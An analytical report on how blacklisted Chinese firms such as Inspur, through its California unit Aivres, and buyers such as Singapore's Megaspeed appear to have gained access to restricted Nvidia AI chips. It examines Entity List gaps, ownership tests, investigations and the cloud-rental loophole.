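Inspur began as a state-owned electronics factory, and its transistors flew on China's first satellite in 1970, according to Air Freight News' *In blacklisting Inspur, US targets partner used by Intel and IBM*. By 2023 it was China's largest server maker, and Intel, IBM and Cisco had worked with it to sell in China.

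Data Center Dynamics' *US government blacklists China's largest server maker Inspur* reports that the Defense Department listed Inspur as linked to the Chinese military in 2020. Intel briefly stopped selling it chips, but resumed because the department's list carried no sanctions. The article adds that President Biden banned Americans from investing in the company in 2021. BIS then added the parent company, Inspur Group, to the Entity List with effect from 2 March 2023 (*Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List*, 2023).

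Suppliers did not know which Inspur companies the listing covered. Most of the server business belonged to a subsidiary with shares traded in Shenzhen, Inspur Electronic Information Industry (Inspur Electronic), which had sales of nearly $10 billion in 2021. Within days, investors were asking executives of Nvidia and AMD about their dealings with Inspur. AMD said it was seeking clarification of the rules, according to Al Jazeera's *US tech firms grapple with latest curbs on China’s Inspur*. The Commerce Department said it was reviewing the entry and would update it "as appropriate".

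Under the "legally distinct" standard, the subsidiaries could still buy for themselves. But if BIS intended this, it had restricted a holding company and left the server business unrestricted. AMD's question was reasonable, because a supplier that wrongly assumed the subsidiaries were exempt would break the law, while one that wrongly assumed they were covered would give up a very large customer unnecessarily.

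BIS took two years to list the subsidiaries. On 25 March 2025, in the rule that listed Nettrix, it added Inspur Electronic, Inspur Taiwan, a software company, a Beijing unit and two Hong Kong units. It accused them of helping Inspur develop supercomputers for military use, particularly by acquiring or trying to acquire American goods. Inspur Group did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

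The entries also show how much work it takes to list a large company by name. Inspur's Chinese name, Langchao, means "wave" or "tide", so BIS included aliases such as "Wave Electronic Information Industry". It gave 19 addresses for Inspur Electronic. The same street number in Jinan appears on "Inspur Road", "Wave Road" and "Langchao Road", presumably because documents translated the street name differently. The name Aivres does not appear in the rule.

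### From Inspur Systems to Aivres

Inspur's California subsidiary, Inspur Systems, assembled and sold servers. It changed its name to Aivres Systems about two months after BIS listed Inspur Group. Nvidia later named Aivres among the companies that would build servers with its Blackwell chips, AI processors that US rules bar from sale to China.

Asia Times reported that Inspur Electronic's interim report of August 2023 listed Aivres as a wholly owned American unit. The 2023 annual report, published in April 2024, mentioned neither Aivres nor any other American operations. A columnist at the Chinese financial site Eastmoney said Aivres had become a sister company instead of a subsidiary.

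| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 March 2023 | BIS lists Inspur Group |
| About May 2023 | Inspur Systems becomes Aivres Systems |
| August 2023 | Inspur Electronic reports Aivres as a wholly owned unit |
| December 2023 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee urges BIS to trace the ownership of companies under sanctions |
| April 2024 | Inspur Electronic's annual report no longer mentions Aivres |
| 25 March 2025 | BIS lists six more Inspur companies, but not Aivres |
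| November 2025 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that Inspur has a 33 percent stake |
| 6 September 2026 | The *New York Times* publishes its investigation of Aivres |
| 25 November 2026 | CBS News reports on Aivres and a second Chinese-owned buyer |

The new name had no effect on the company's legal position. Inspur Systems was already a separate American corporation when BIS listed its parent, and it could have gone on buying chips under its old name. But renaming it Aivres Systems made its connection to the parent harder to notice. A supplier's software would probably have flagged "Inspur Systems" as a near match for "Inspur Group" for an employee to check, whereas "Aivres Systems" would have passed without a check.

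The change could also be innocent, since a subsidiary that may lawfully trade has good reason to drop a name that leads banks, customers and freight companies to turn it away by mistake. The change alone does not establish that Inspur meant to evade the controls. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, a rival American server maker, has accused Inspur of violating sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware, but it made the allegation during a patent dispute.

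Aivres's disappearance from Inspur Electronic's financial reports is harder to interpret. If Inspur Electronic sold or transferred Aivres, it would have had no reason to keep reporting it as a subsidiary. But corporate records still showed Inspur Electronic as the sole owner in early 2025, according to press reports, which contradicts the columnist's account. Some Chinese commentators have claimed that China Greatwall Technology, a state-owned company that is not on the Entity List, now controls Aivres, but Asia Times noted that they cited no official announcement.

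### What the 33 percent means

Some reports describe the 33 percent as Inspur's stake in Aivres. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* puts it more precisely: the one-third stake is in the company that owns Aivres. Suppose that company is Inspur Electronic. Inspur Group's indirect share of Aivres is then

share of Inspur Electronic × Inspur Electronic's share of Aivres = 33% × 100% = 33%

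This is well below the 50 percent threshold of an ownership test. But Inspur Electronic has also been a listed firm since March 2025, and on these figures it owns all of Aivres. An ownership test applied only to Inspur Group would therefore not cover Aivres, while one applied to every listed firm in the chain would. If Aivres has moved to a different parent, whether the test covers it depends on who owns that parent. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports that Aivres does not publish its ownership.

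A supplier could reasonably have reached either conclusion from the press reports. To tell which was right, it would have needed a current shareholder register for every company in the chain. It would also have had to check again each time BIS changed the list, because a new listing further up the chain can change the result even if the ownership percentages stay the same.

### The New York Times investigation

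The *New York Times* published *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America’s Best A.I. Chips* on 6 September 2026. Its reporters examined thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and supply contracts, and visited sites in China, Southeast Asia and California. They interviewed more than a dozen current and former officials, technology executives and analysts. The trade figures came from an analysis by the newspaper and ImportGenius, a company that sells shipping data.

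Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of advanced technology to Southeast Asia. More than $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips. A rack of 72 chips is commonly quoted at about $3 million, so $3 billion would buy around 1,000 racks, or about 72,000 chips. The actual number depends on which machines Aivres sold.

The combination of methods matters because each kind of evidence is incomplete. A shipping record can show that a server left California for a company in Malaysia, and its declared value, but not who logs in to it a month later. To find that out, the reporters needed the contracts, visits and interviews. They concluded that the servers ultimately served Chinese customers, including ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the e-commerce group Alibaba.

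IANS's *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026) recounts that the newspaper also found Aivres had kept Inspur's California offices and staff after changing its name. This is good evidence that the business carried on as before, but weaker evidence on whether Aivres was still taking instructions from China. Four anonymous officials told the newspaper that the federal government had begun looking into Aivres, but it was unclear how far the inquiry had got.

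John Rizzo, an Nvidia spokesman, said the company does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners, who work with it to make sure sales comply with US export controls. The Asia Times and IANS accounts of the investigation include no reply from Aivres or Inspur. Shares in Inspur Electronic fell 3.8 percent the day after the report came out. The Eastmoney columnist argued that US restrictions on Aivres would not hurt the listed company, because Aivres was no longer its subsidiary, but he thought the wider Inspur group would lose a supply of high-end chips.

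### Most of the reported trade went to Southeast Asia

Several secondhand reports got the destination wrong. IANS wrote that Inspur had supplied China with technology worth $5.6 billion and that the Blackwell servers had gone from Southeast Asia to China. The headline of Free Press Journal's *Inspur Group Allegedly Bypassed US AI Chip Curbs* (2026) also gives China as the destination. The $5.6 billion is the value of exports to Southeast Asia, where data centres can give Chinese customers remote access to the servers.

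Asia Times got this right but made a similar mistake about an earlier story. It wrote that the *Wall Street Journal* had found that some Aivres servers were diverted into China. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the same story, 32 racks stayed in Jakarta, where the Shanghai startup INF Tech rented their computing power.

The difference determines which rule could have applied. Moving a Blackwell server from Malaysia to China without a licence breaks the export rules. At the time of the *New York Times* investigation, renting out a server in Malaysia to a Chinese company generally did not, because the rental was not an export. The investigation does not rule out that some servers also went on to China. But most of the trade it described depended on who could buy and rent the machines, so counting all $5.6 billion as smuggled goods would put too much of the blame on border controls.

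### Why a sale in California is not an export

Nvidia did not need an export licence to sell chips to Aivres in California. A delivery between American companies inside the United States is not an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country, however powerful the chips are and whoever owns the buyer. In addition, the statute that authorises BIS to keep the Entity List provides for a list of "foreign persons", and Aivres is a California corporation.

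Aivres became the exporter when it shipped the finished servers abroad, so it was responsible for checking the buyer. It had to establish whether exports to the destination needed a licence, whether the recipient was on the Entity List, and whether the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. A sale to an unlisted Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could pass all of these tests even though Aivres itself had a Chinese parent, because the headquarters test applies to the recipient and not to the exporter.

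An independent exporter that suspects its customer of working for a Chinese company has some reason to refuse the sale, because it would be risking a penalty for a single order. Aivres faced the same penalty, but it had less reason to refuse because serving Chinese companies abroad was a large part of its business.

Nvidia still had some legal exposure, because General Prohibition Ten can apply to a domestic sale if the seller knows that the goods will leave the country in violation of the rules. But if every onward shipment was lawful, Nvidia could sell to Aivres even if it knew that Aivres had a Chinese parent.

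Aivres could have broken the rules in at least two ways. It could have shipped restricted chips without a licence to companies headquartered in China, or bought chips on behalf of Inspur, which the law forbids wherever the buyer is. The *New York Times* found that Aivres served its Chinese parent's global business, but this does not show whether it bought chips on Inspur's behalf. The "legally distinct" standard allows a subsidiary to earn money for its parent. Investigators would need to know who negotiated the contracts with the data centres, who paid for the chips, who owned the servers after delivery and whether Aivres's managers could refuse instructions from Inspur.

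A chipmaker can therefore tell little from an American billing address about where its chips will end up. Nvidia could require a domestic server maker to name its ultimate parent and foreign customers as a condition of supply, but the regulations do not make it do so for an ordinary domestic sale. Requiring this for every domestic sale would burden thousands of American buyers who never export anything. A narrower duty would make more sense, perhaps one that covers only sales of large numbers of advanced chips to companies that resell them abroad.

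Investigators also have some advantages when the exporter is American. They can subpoena Aivres's records, visit its warehouse and bring a case in an American court, none of which is easy with a trading company in Kuala Lumpur. The *New York Times* reconstructed billions of dollars of trade from shipping data and documents. Officials with access to the company's export filings should be able to do the same faster.

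### Chinese-owned buyers in California

In CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on 25 November, Josh Boswell reported that at least two of Nvidia's California customers, Aivres and the San Jose data centre company RiCloud AI, had Chinese owners.

*CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) used dozens of corporate filings and court records to examine Nvidia's business relationships since 2023. RiCloud's parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed in Hong Kong. Nvidia's filings classify its sales to RiCloud as domestic, which accurately describes where the sales took place but does not show that the buyer's parent is Chinese.

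Nvidia gave RiCloud partner status in December 2025, about ten weeks after RiCloud's incorporation, and later made it a preferred cloud partner with priority access to chips and technical support. In its guidance on diversion, BIS tells sellers to look out for AI chip buyers founded after October 2022, and RiCloud was founded about three years after that date. CBS also reported that Yuxing's chief executive, Cong Yu, has a degree from a Chinese military university. A careful seller would want to know this, although it is not evidence that he has diverted anything.

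In 2026 RiCloud agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company previously known for importing whisky. The contract was worth $120 million, or $400,000 a server. The deal resembles the example in BIS's guidance of a bakery ordering lasers. The importer may have a real plan to enter the computing business, as plenty of other companies have moved into AI. But the supplier needs to ask about the plan and find out who will use the servers and who is paying for them.

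None of this establishes that RiCloud broke the law. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned California* (2026) reports that the US government has not accused either company of wrongdoing. CBS did not accuse Nvidia of wrongdoing either. Some of the chips went to companies in Southeast Asia through leases or resales, which can be lawful.

RiCloud is in one respect a harder case for the Entity List than Aivres. Faisal's account does not describe Yuxing as being on the list, so even a complete record of RiCloud's owners might not include a listed company. The headquarters test would cover RiCloud if it took delivery of advanced chips in Singapore, because its parent is in Shenzhen, but the test does not apply in San Jose, because delivery there involves no export. TweakTown's *Loophole* had earlier described the same gap, reporting that ByteDance rented Nvidia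 chips from the American company Oracle and used them in the United States, so nothing crossed a border.

### The present legal status of Aivres

As of early December 2026, Aivres was not on the Entity List, and Nvidia still ranked it as an "elite" partner, the top tier of its programme. In November, BIS added seven companies to the list because of a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) lists all seven, which are in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The best known, Megaspeed, got its Nvidia hardware from Aivres, according to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*.

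The 50 percent rule does not currently apply to Aivres because BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Its return might make little difference to purchases in California, since Asia Times describes the rule as covering foreign companies that listed firms own, and a domestic sale would still not be an export. The rule's return could matter a great deal to any subsidiary that Aivres or Inspur has in Southeast Asia. The headquarters test, which is in force, may already require a licence for advanced chips going to such a subsidiary if its ultimate parent is in China.

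BIS could still restrict Aivres without adding it to the Entity List. It could write to the company and require a licence for particular shipments or customers. If it found a violation, or evidence that one was imminent, it could issue a denial order, which can bar an American company from exporting. It has not announced either step, and the federal inquiry that the *New York Times* reported has produced no public charge.

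## Megaspeed: a Singapore buyer of disputed ownership

Megaspeed International, the Singapore company that reportedly got its Nvidia hardware from Aivres, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Unlike Huawei, Sugon and Inspur, it was not on the Entity List while it built its business, and none of the published accounts describes its former Chinese owner as a listed firm. Megaspeed had already imported billions of dollars' worth of chips when BIS added it to the list on 23 November 2026.

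Whether those sales were lawful depends largely on the headquarters test. Suppliers needed a licence to send advanced chips even to Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia if the company was Chinese under that test, but generally not if it was Singaporean. Investigators are also asking whether some chips went on to China without a licence, which would be illegal whoever owned Megaspeed.

### From 7Road to Swiftdata

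Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese games company 7Road Holdings. In March 2023, five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold it to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, and it took the name Megaspeed. Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang, controlled the buyer and became Megaspeed's managing director. In November 2023 her company sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a newly created Singapore company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) gives the main dates, and *Who is Megaspeed* (Thairath Online, 2025), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, identifies the people behind the two buyers.

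Nvidia appointed Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the second sale, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia may have been vetting Megaspeed for months by then. But Swiftdata had almost no history to check, so Nvidia must have relied mainly on what it knew about Tan, Alice Huang and the business she was selling.

Megaspeed was incorporated in 2015, so it would have passed BIS's recommended check for customers founded after October 2022. A seller would have learned more by asking when the company last changed its name, owner or line of business, because all three had changed in 2023.

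The second sale came within weeks of BIS's announcement of the headquarters test. It replaced a British Virgin Islands parent under a Chinese businesswoman with a Singaporean parent under a Singaporean. The earlier parent is hard to classify under the test. The timing suggests that the sale may have been a response to the test, but a Singaporean owner would also have made it easier to deal with banks and landlords. To tell whether the sale was genuine, investigators would need to know what Tan paid, where he got the money, and whether anyone kept a right to buy the company back or direct its managers.

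### Who ran the company

Nvidia told Bloomberg that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. The registered ownership fits the claim about shareholders, but the claim that the company operated entirely outside China is more doubtful.

A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, summarises what the *New York Times* had found a few days earlier. The few employees at Megaspeed's near-empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore said they rarely saw its executives, who were mostly based in China. The letter places the chief executive, a Singaporean whom it calls James Tan, in Shanghai. These details point towards China if "headquarters" means the place from which senior managers direct a company, but they are irrelevant if it means the registered office.

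Alice Huang's position is also unclear. By Liang's account, she was a director and managing director only from March to November 2023, but Megaspeed says she did not leave the company until 30 August 2025. The Department of Justice (2026), in a joint statement with the Commerce Department, describes her as chief executive when American agents interviewed her in June 2025, 19 months after her company had sold Megaspeed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* that Nvidia's lawyer told a White House official that Huang was "not as important" at Megaspeed as she made out.

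Founders often keep running a business after selling it, so her later role does not prove that she secretly still owned it. But a supplier that checked only the list of directors would have thought she had left.

In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, reported that Megaspeed has "a web of ultimate beneficial owners" who may have ties to China. This conflicts with the account of a single Singaporean owner with one holding company. The finding is still weak because C4ADS says only that the owners "may" have ties to China, and such ties could range from a business partnership to holding shares on someone's behalf. The finding contradicts Nvidia only if the ties amount to ownership or control.

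Reporters have struggled to find the owner. Tan is the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, and Liang writes that his whereabouts are unclear. When reporters from her newspaper, the *Straits Times*, visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. Many lawful holding companies have no office of their own, but Swiftdata owns the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

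### Billions in purchases from $5.7 million in cash

At the end of 2023 Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, or around 136,000 chips, according to the Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Bloomberg used. More than half were Blackwell chips. The imports were worth about 800 times the cash:

$4,600 million ÷ $5.7 million ≈ 807

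The totals in the press have grown since the first reports, but they do not all measure the same thing:

| Reported | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About $2 billion | Megaspeed's purchases, in early reports |
| December 2025 | At least $4.6 billion | Imports from 2023 to November 2025 |
| October 2026 | At least $4.8 billion | Purchases by a Megaspeed affiliate |
| November 2026 | At least $7.5 billion | Chips reaching Chinese companies through a network linked to Alice Huang |

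The $4.8 billion figure comes from the *New York Times* and is repeated in EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Says Megaspeed Ties Were Routine After China Intelligence Report* (2026). The $7.5 billion figure comes from the South Korean broadcaster YTN, which cited Reuters and The Information. This figure covers a network of companies, so it is not an updated total for Megaspeed. The headline of EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) says these chips "reach China", but the summary below it says they reached Chinese companies, which could include companies using them abroad. C4ADS also gives $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports, but it credits Bloomberg and the *New York Times*, so its report is not independent confirmation.

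The gap between $5.7 million and $4.6 billion means that somebody else supplied most of the money, and Megaspeed did not explain to Bloomberg who. The gap is not evidence of a crime, because a young cloud company can borrow against the chips, lease them, or ask a large customer to pay in advance. But a seller extending credit or shipping on this scale could reasonably have insisted on knowing where the money came from.

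Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce group that rents chips from Megaspeed, may be part of the answer. Liang reports that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix, allegedly to buy Nvidia servers. A customer may lawfully finance its supplier. But if Alibaba paid for the servers, took all of their computing power and could claim them if Megaspeed failed, Megaspeed would look more like Alibaba's purchasing agent than a separate business. The terms of the arrangement would show which it is. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips subject to US export restrictions.

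### Checking the imports against the data centres

American officials who visited a Malaysian data centre found export-controlled chips still in their boxes, according to Cotton's letter. Chips often arrive before the power and cooling are ready, so this may have been an ordinary delay. But uninstalled chips are also easier to ship elsewhere. Officials cannot tell from one visit whether chips are waiting to be installed or to be shipped on, though they might be able to if they returned a few months later.

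Bloomberg took a different approach and compared Megaspeed's imports with its data centres. It found more chips than the known sites seemed to account for. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that US officials had noticed the same discrepancy. The calculation behind such a check is simple, because every working chip needs electricity:

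power needed = number of chips × power per installed chip × overhead for cooling and losses

Suppose that each chip, with its share of the server and network, draws 1.5 kilowatts, and that cooling and losses add 30 percent. Megaspeed's imports would then need

136,000 × 1.5 kW × 1.3 ≈ 265,000 kW, or 265 megawatts

If the known sites could supply 150 megawatts (an invented figure), they could run about 77,000 chips, leaving 59,000 unaccounted for. But if each chip used 1.2 kilowatts, with a 20 percent overhead, they could run about 104,000, leaving 32,000. Because the result depends so much on these assumptions, a quantity check can detect tens of thousands of missing chips, but not a few hundred.

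A large gap does not prove diversion either. The missing chips might be in boxes, in rented space that Megaspeed had not disclosed, or at a site still under construction. But the check lets a supplier ask the customer where the other 59,000 chips are, and the customer can answer with addresses and serial numbers. The check does not require knowing who owns the company. A supplier could run it before each new order and hold back the next shipment until the last one was in use.

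### Nvidia's count and Megaspeed's denial

Nvidia says it inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times, accounted for all the chips and found no evidence of diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, repeated this in an interview on 29 October 2026. He said Nvidia had looked everywhere Megaspeed had installed its chips and had "counted every one", and that he thought the US government had done so too (*Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal*, 2026). Bloomberg's 2025 investigation also reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

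A full count of the chips would be better evidence than Bloomberg's comparison, which depends on knowing every site. Deception would be difficult if inspectors matched serial numbers against sales records and visited all the sites at about the same time. If they only counted boxes at one site in March and another in June, they could count the same chips twice. Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and server makers, as Tom's Hardware points out, so it would need their sales records as well as its own. Even a perfect count would not show who had paid for the chips or who was using them.

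Nvidia had reason to find nothing wrong, since Megaspeed was a very large customer. That doesn't mean the count was wrong, but somebody other than Nvidia should repeat it.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with the laws of every country concerned, including US export controls. On 12 November 2026 it announced that an American law firm would take an inventory of all its chips and review its compliance. If the law firm publishes serial numbers and locations, outsiders can compare them with the customs data.

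Two later Bloomberg reports are harder to reconcile with Nvidia's account. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia hardware afterwards. The imports may have been earlier orders still in transit, or servers from other companies. Nvidia's internal list does not bind a server maker that already has the chips, whereas an Entity List entry would have bound every seller.

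The other report concerns a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Two Chinese companies installed restricted Blackwell chips there, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), which carried the Bloomberg story. Bloomberg traced one rack of GB300 chips to Gigabyte Technology, a Taiwanese server maker, according to Bonifacic's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* (2026). To show that Megaspeed had sent the chips, an investigator would have to match their serial numbers to its purchases.

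### The investigations and the pause at Commerce

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents inspected the company together with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. This sequence comes from a joint statement the two departments issued on 17 November 2026, after the *New York Times* had published an account less favourable to them.

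The newspaper reported on 9 November that Commerce had halted its investigation after Nvidia intervened (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents on the case to say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given him permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep following the rules strictly, according to a Commerce official. Some officials thought that the contact broke procedure and could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause.

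The most damaging explanation is that a large company used its access to a senior official to stop an inquiry into its customer. Kessler's reply counts against this, although the account of it comes from his own department. Passing the case to prosecutors who can bring criminal charges also seems an odd way to protect Megaspeed. A second explanation is that the Justice Department stepped in because of the email, to avoid tainting the evidence. The joint statement, which does not mention Teter's email, implies a third, that prosecutors took over in the ordinary way because the June inspection had made the case more serious. The date of the Justice Department's request and its stated reason would help show which explanation is right.

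The pause also does not explain why BIS took so long to list Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports that the company was shifting Nvidia technology to China, and CBS News' *Lutnick agrees to testify as Bessent blames him* reports that he holds Lutnick responsible for not barring the exports. BIS listed Megaspeed 17 months after agents interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. The company knew about the investigation from that interview at the latest, so those 17 months cannot be explained by the need to avoid alerting a suspect, which sometimes leads agencies to delay a listing.

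Congress is now looking into this. By 2 December Jensen Huang had testified to two House committees behind closed doors. Lutnick had been expected at a public Senate hearing on 10 December but agreed to a closed-door interview instead (Zimmermann, 2026, *Lutnick agrees to closed-door Senate banking committee interview*).

By October 2025, Singapore's police were investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of local law, which they did not specify. Singapore's government says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions, so a case there would need an offence under Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the investigation was continuing, and that companies should not use Singapore as "a conduit" to get around American controls.

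No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had become public by late November 2026, and no court has ruled on any of the allegations. The register shows who formally owned Megaspeed and when, and the customs data are good evidence of how much it imported. Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent a chip to China, or that a Chinese person or company controlled it after November 2023. Prosecutors could bring an export case by proving either that Megaspeed wilfully diverted chips or that it wilfully took unlicensed deliveries while it had its headquarters in China.

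### What the listing covers

BIS needed much less than this to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny notes that BIS cited only the risk of diversion and did not find that any had happened. Supplying Megaspeed with anything covered by the US export rules now requires a licence, with a presumption of denial. BIS listed six other companies at the same time: Swiftdata, four Megaspeed affiliates in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. It also recorded Megaspeed's old name, "7Road International", as an alias, so a search for that name will now produce a match.

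Neither 7Road Holdings nor Huang Le Limited is among the seven. Under the "legally distinct" standard, both can keep buying goods for themselves, and so could any new company that Tan or Alice Huang set up. An ownership test would not change this, because BIS has listed neither person.

American law does not generally stop a Malaysian landlord from renting floor space to a listed firm, but the listing prompted Malaysia to discourage this. Within a day, its trade ministry said that the country's investment agency would advise every data centre operator not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Nvidia still named Megaspeed as an official cloud partner in its partner directory on 24 November, almost a year and a half after it had stopped selling to the company (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to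 Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*).

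## Renting computing power instead of buying chips

Alibaba rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia from Megaspeed. Nobody could have shipped those chips to Alibaba in China without a licence. Investigators are asking where Megaspeed's chips went, but Alibaba needed no American licence to use the rented chips over a network. From 2009 until November 2026, BIS treated renting out computing power as a service that the export rules did not cover.

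### The 2009 opinion

In October 2008 a company asked BIS whether a firm counted as an exporter if it let customers store data and run programs on its machines over the internet. BIS (2009) replied in January that the rules did not apply to this service, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. Nixon Peabody's *The export control implications of cloud computing* (2011) concluded that BIS had put the burden of compliance on the customer.

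A provider still made an export if it sent the customer controlled software or unpublished technical instructions. American providers also needed a licence if they knew their service would directly help missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS warned that Treasury sanctions might require a separate licence. But the weapons rule applied only if the provider knew about the work, and the company had told BIS that providers could not see what their customers were running. A provider that neither asks who the customer is nor looks at the work will seldom learn anything that triggers the rule.

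BIS also had to decide how an existing licence exception applied to cloud services. The exception let exporters ship computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS exempted cloud services from this condition where customers drew on a changing pool of machines and nobody could tell which machine was serving whom. That reasoning fits a customer who reserves a whole cluster for years much less well than one who rents an hour on a shared system, because the provider knows exactly which machines the long-term customer is using.

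In 2014 BIS took the same position on customers who use an application on a server without downloading it. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found no export of software, because the customer sends data in and gets processed data back. DeButts (2014) counted this as the agency's third opinion on cloud services. All three came before BIS began to control AI chips in 2022. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), they still applied to remote use of those chips, so data centres could give remote access to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have required a licence.

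People disagree about whether BIS could have changed this without Congress. According to Asia Times, Republican Senator Dave McCormick said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, argues that BIS did have power over data centres abroad, because it could attach conditions to the licences for their chips, but chose not to use it. The access conditions in the old licence exception support Tan's argument. McCormick's claim is stronger for data centres inside the United States, because BIS has no chip export to attach conditions to. The House voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted in November.

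### Listed firms, unlisted firms and resellers

A company selling servers had to treat a listed firm very differently from an unlisted one, but a company renting out the same servers mostly did not. The Entity List requires a licence for goods, software and technology, and a remote customer receives none of the chips. The customer is also not an "end user" under the export rules, which define an end user as someone who both receives and uses an item.

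A listing still mattered a little. Sending controlled software to a listed firm could require a licence that other customers would not need. BIS also publishes reasons for its listings, and a provider that had read about a customer's weapons work would find it hard to deny knowing about it.

For an unlisted Chinese company, renting got round the headquarters test, which applies only to whoever takes delivery of the chips.

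A provider may not know who the final customer is when a reseller opens an account or leases a cluster in its own name and passes on the computing power. Before November 2026 the hidden customer was usually not breaking the export rules, since it could have rented directly. But resale made it harder for providers to apply their own restrictions on China or to notice weapons work. According to NDTV's summary of a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, a former bitcoin miner, Derek Aw, raised money from investors in Dubai and the United States to buy more than 300 servers with Nvidia's H100 chips. His company installed them in a data centre in Brisbane, and three weeks later a company in Beijing was using them.

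### iFlytek and SenseTime

BIS put the voice recognition company iFlytek and the facial recognition company SenseTime on the Entity List in 2019. In March 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that both still had access to advanced American chips. Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls* quotes the main findings. Two iFlytek employees said that the company rented Nvidia A100s, which BIS had restricted five months earlier. Three senior SenseTime employees said that their company had used intermediaries to buy banned components.

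iFlytek and SenseTime were in different legal positions, though people often mention them together, as CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls* does. iFlytek rented computing power as a service, which was probably lawful if its provider had acquired the chips lawfully. SenseTime allegedly acquired hardware, some of it through unlisted subsidiaries. Those subsidiaries could not lawfully buy on its behalf without a licence, and from October 2022 any buyer in China needed one for an A100. SenseTime said it complied with international trade standards.

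iFlytek's employees did not regard the ban on buying as much of an obstacle. They said renting was expensive but workable, and that using chips for a long time was effectively the same as owning them, according to ForkLog's *Media*. The price was not secret. AI-Galaxy, a Shanghai cloud company that had bought its chips before the ban, charged $10 an hour for eight A100s.

### Eleven institutions in the tender documents

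Reuters found better evidence in 2024 in tender documents published by Chinese public bodies. It reviewed more than 50 from the previous year and identified at least 11 state-linked institutions that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services (report carried by VOA as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*). Four of the 11 named Amazon Web Services (AWS), and they used Chinese intermediaries rather than dealing with it directly.

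Most of the sums were small. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips, through a company called Yunda Technology. The Southern University of Science and Technology paid another supplier 196,000 yuan for four months on a server with eight A100s, according to Reuters' list of the institutions. At the exchange rate Reuters used, that comes to

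$27,440 ÷ (4 months × 730 hours) ≈ $9.40 an hour

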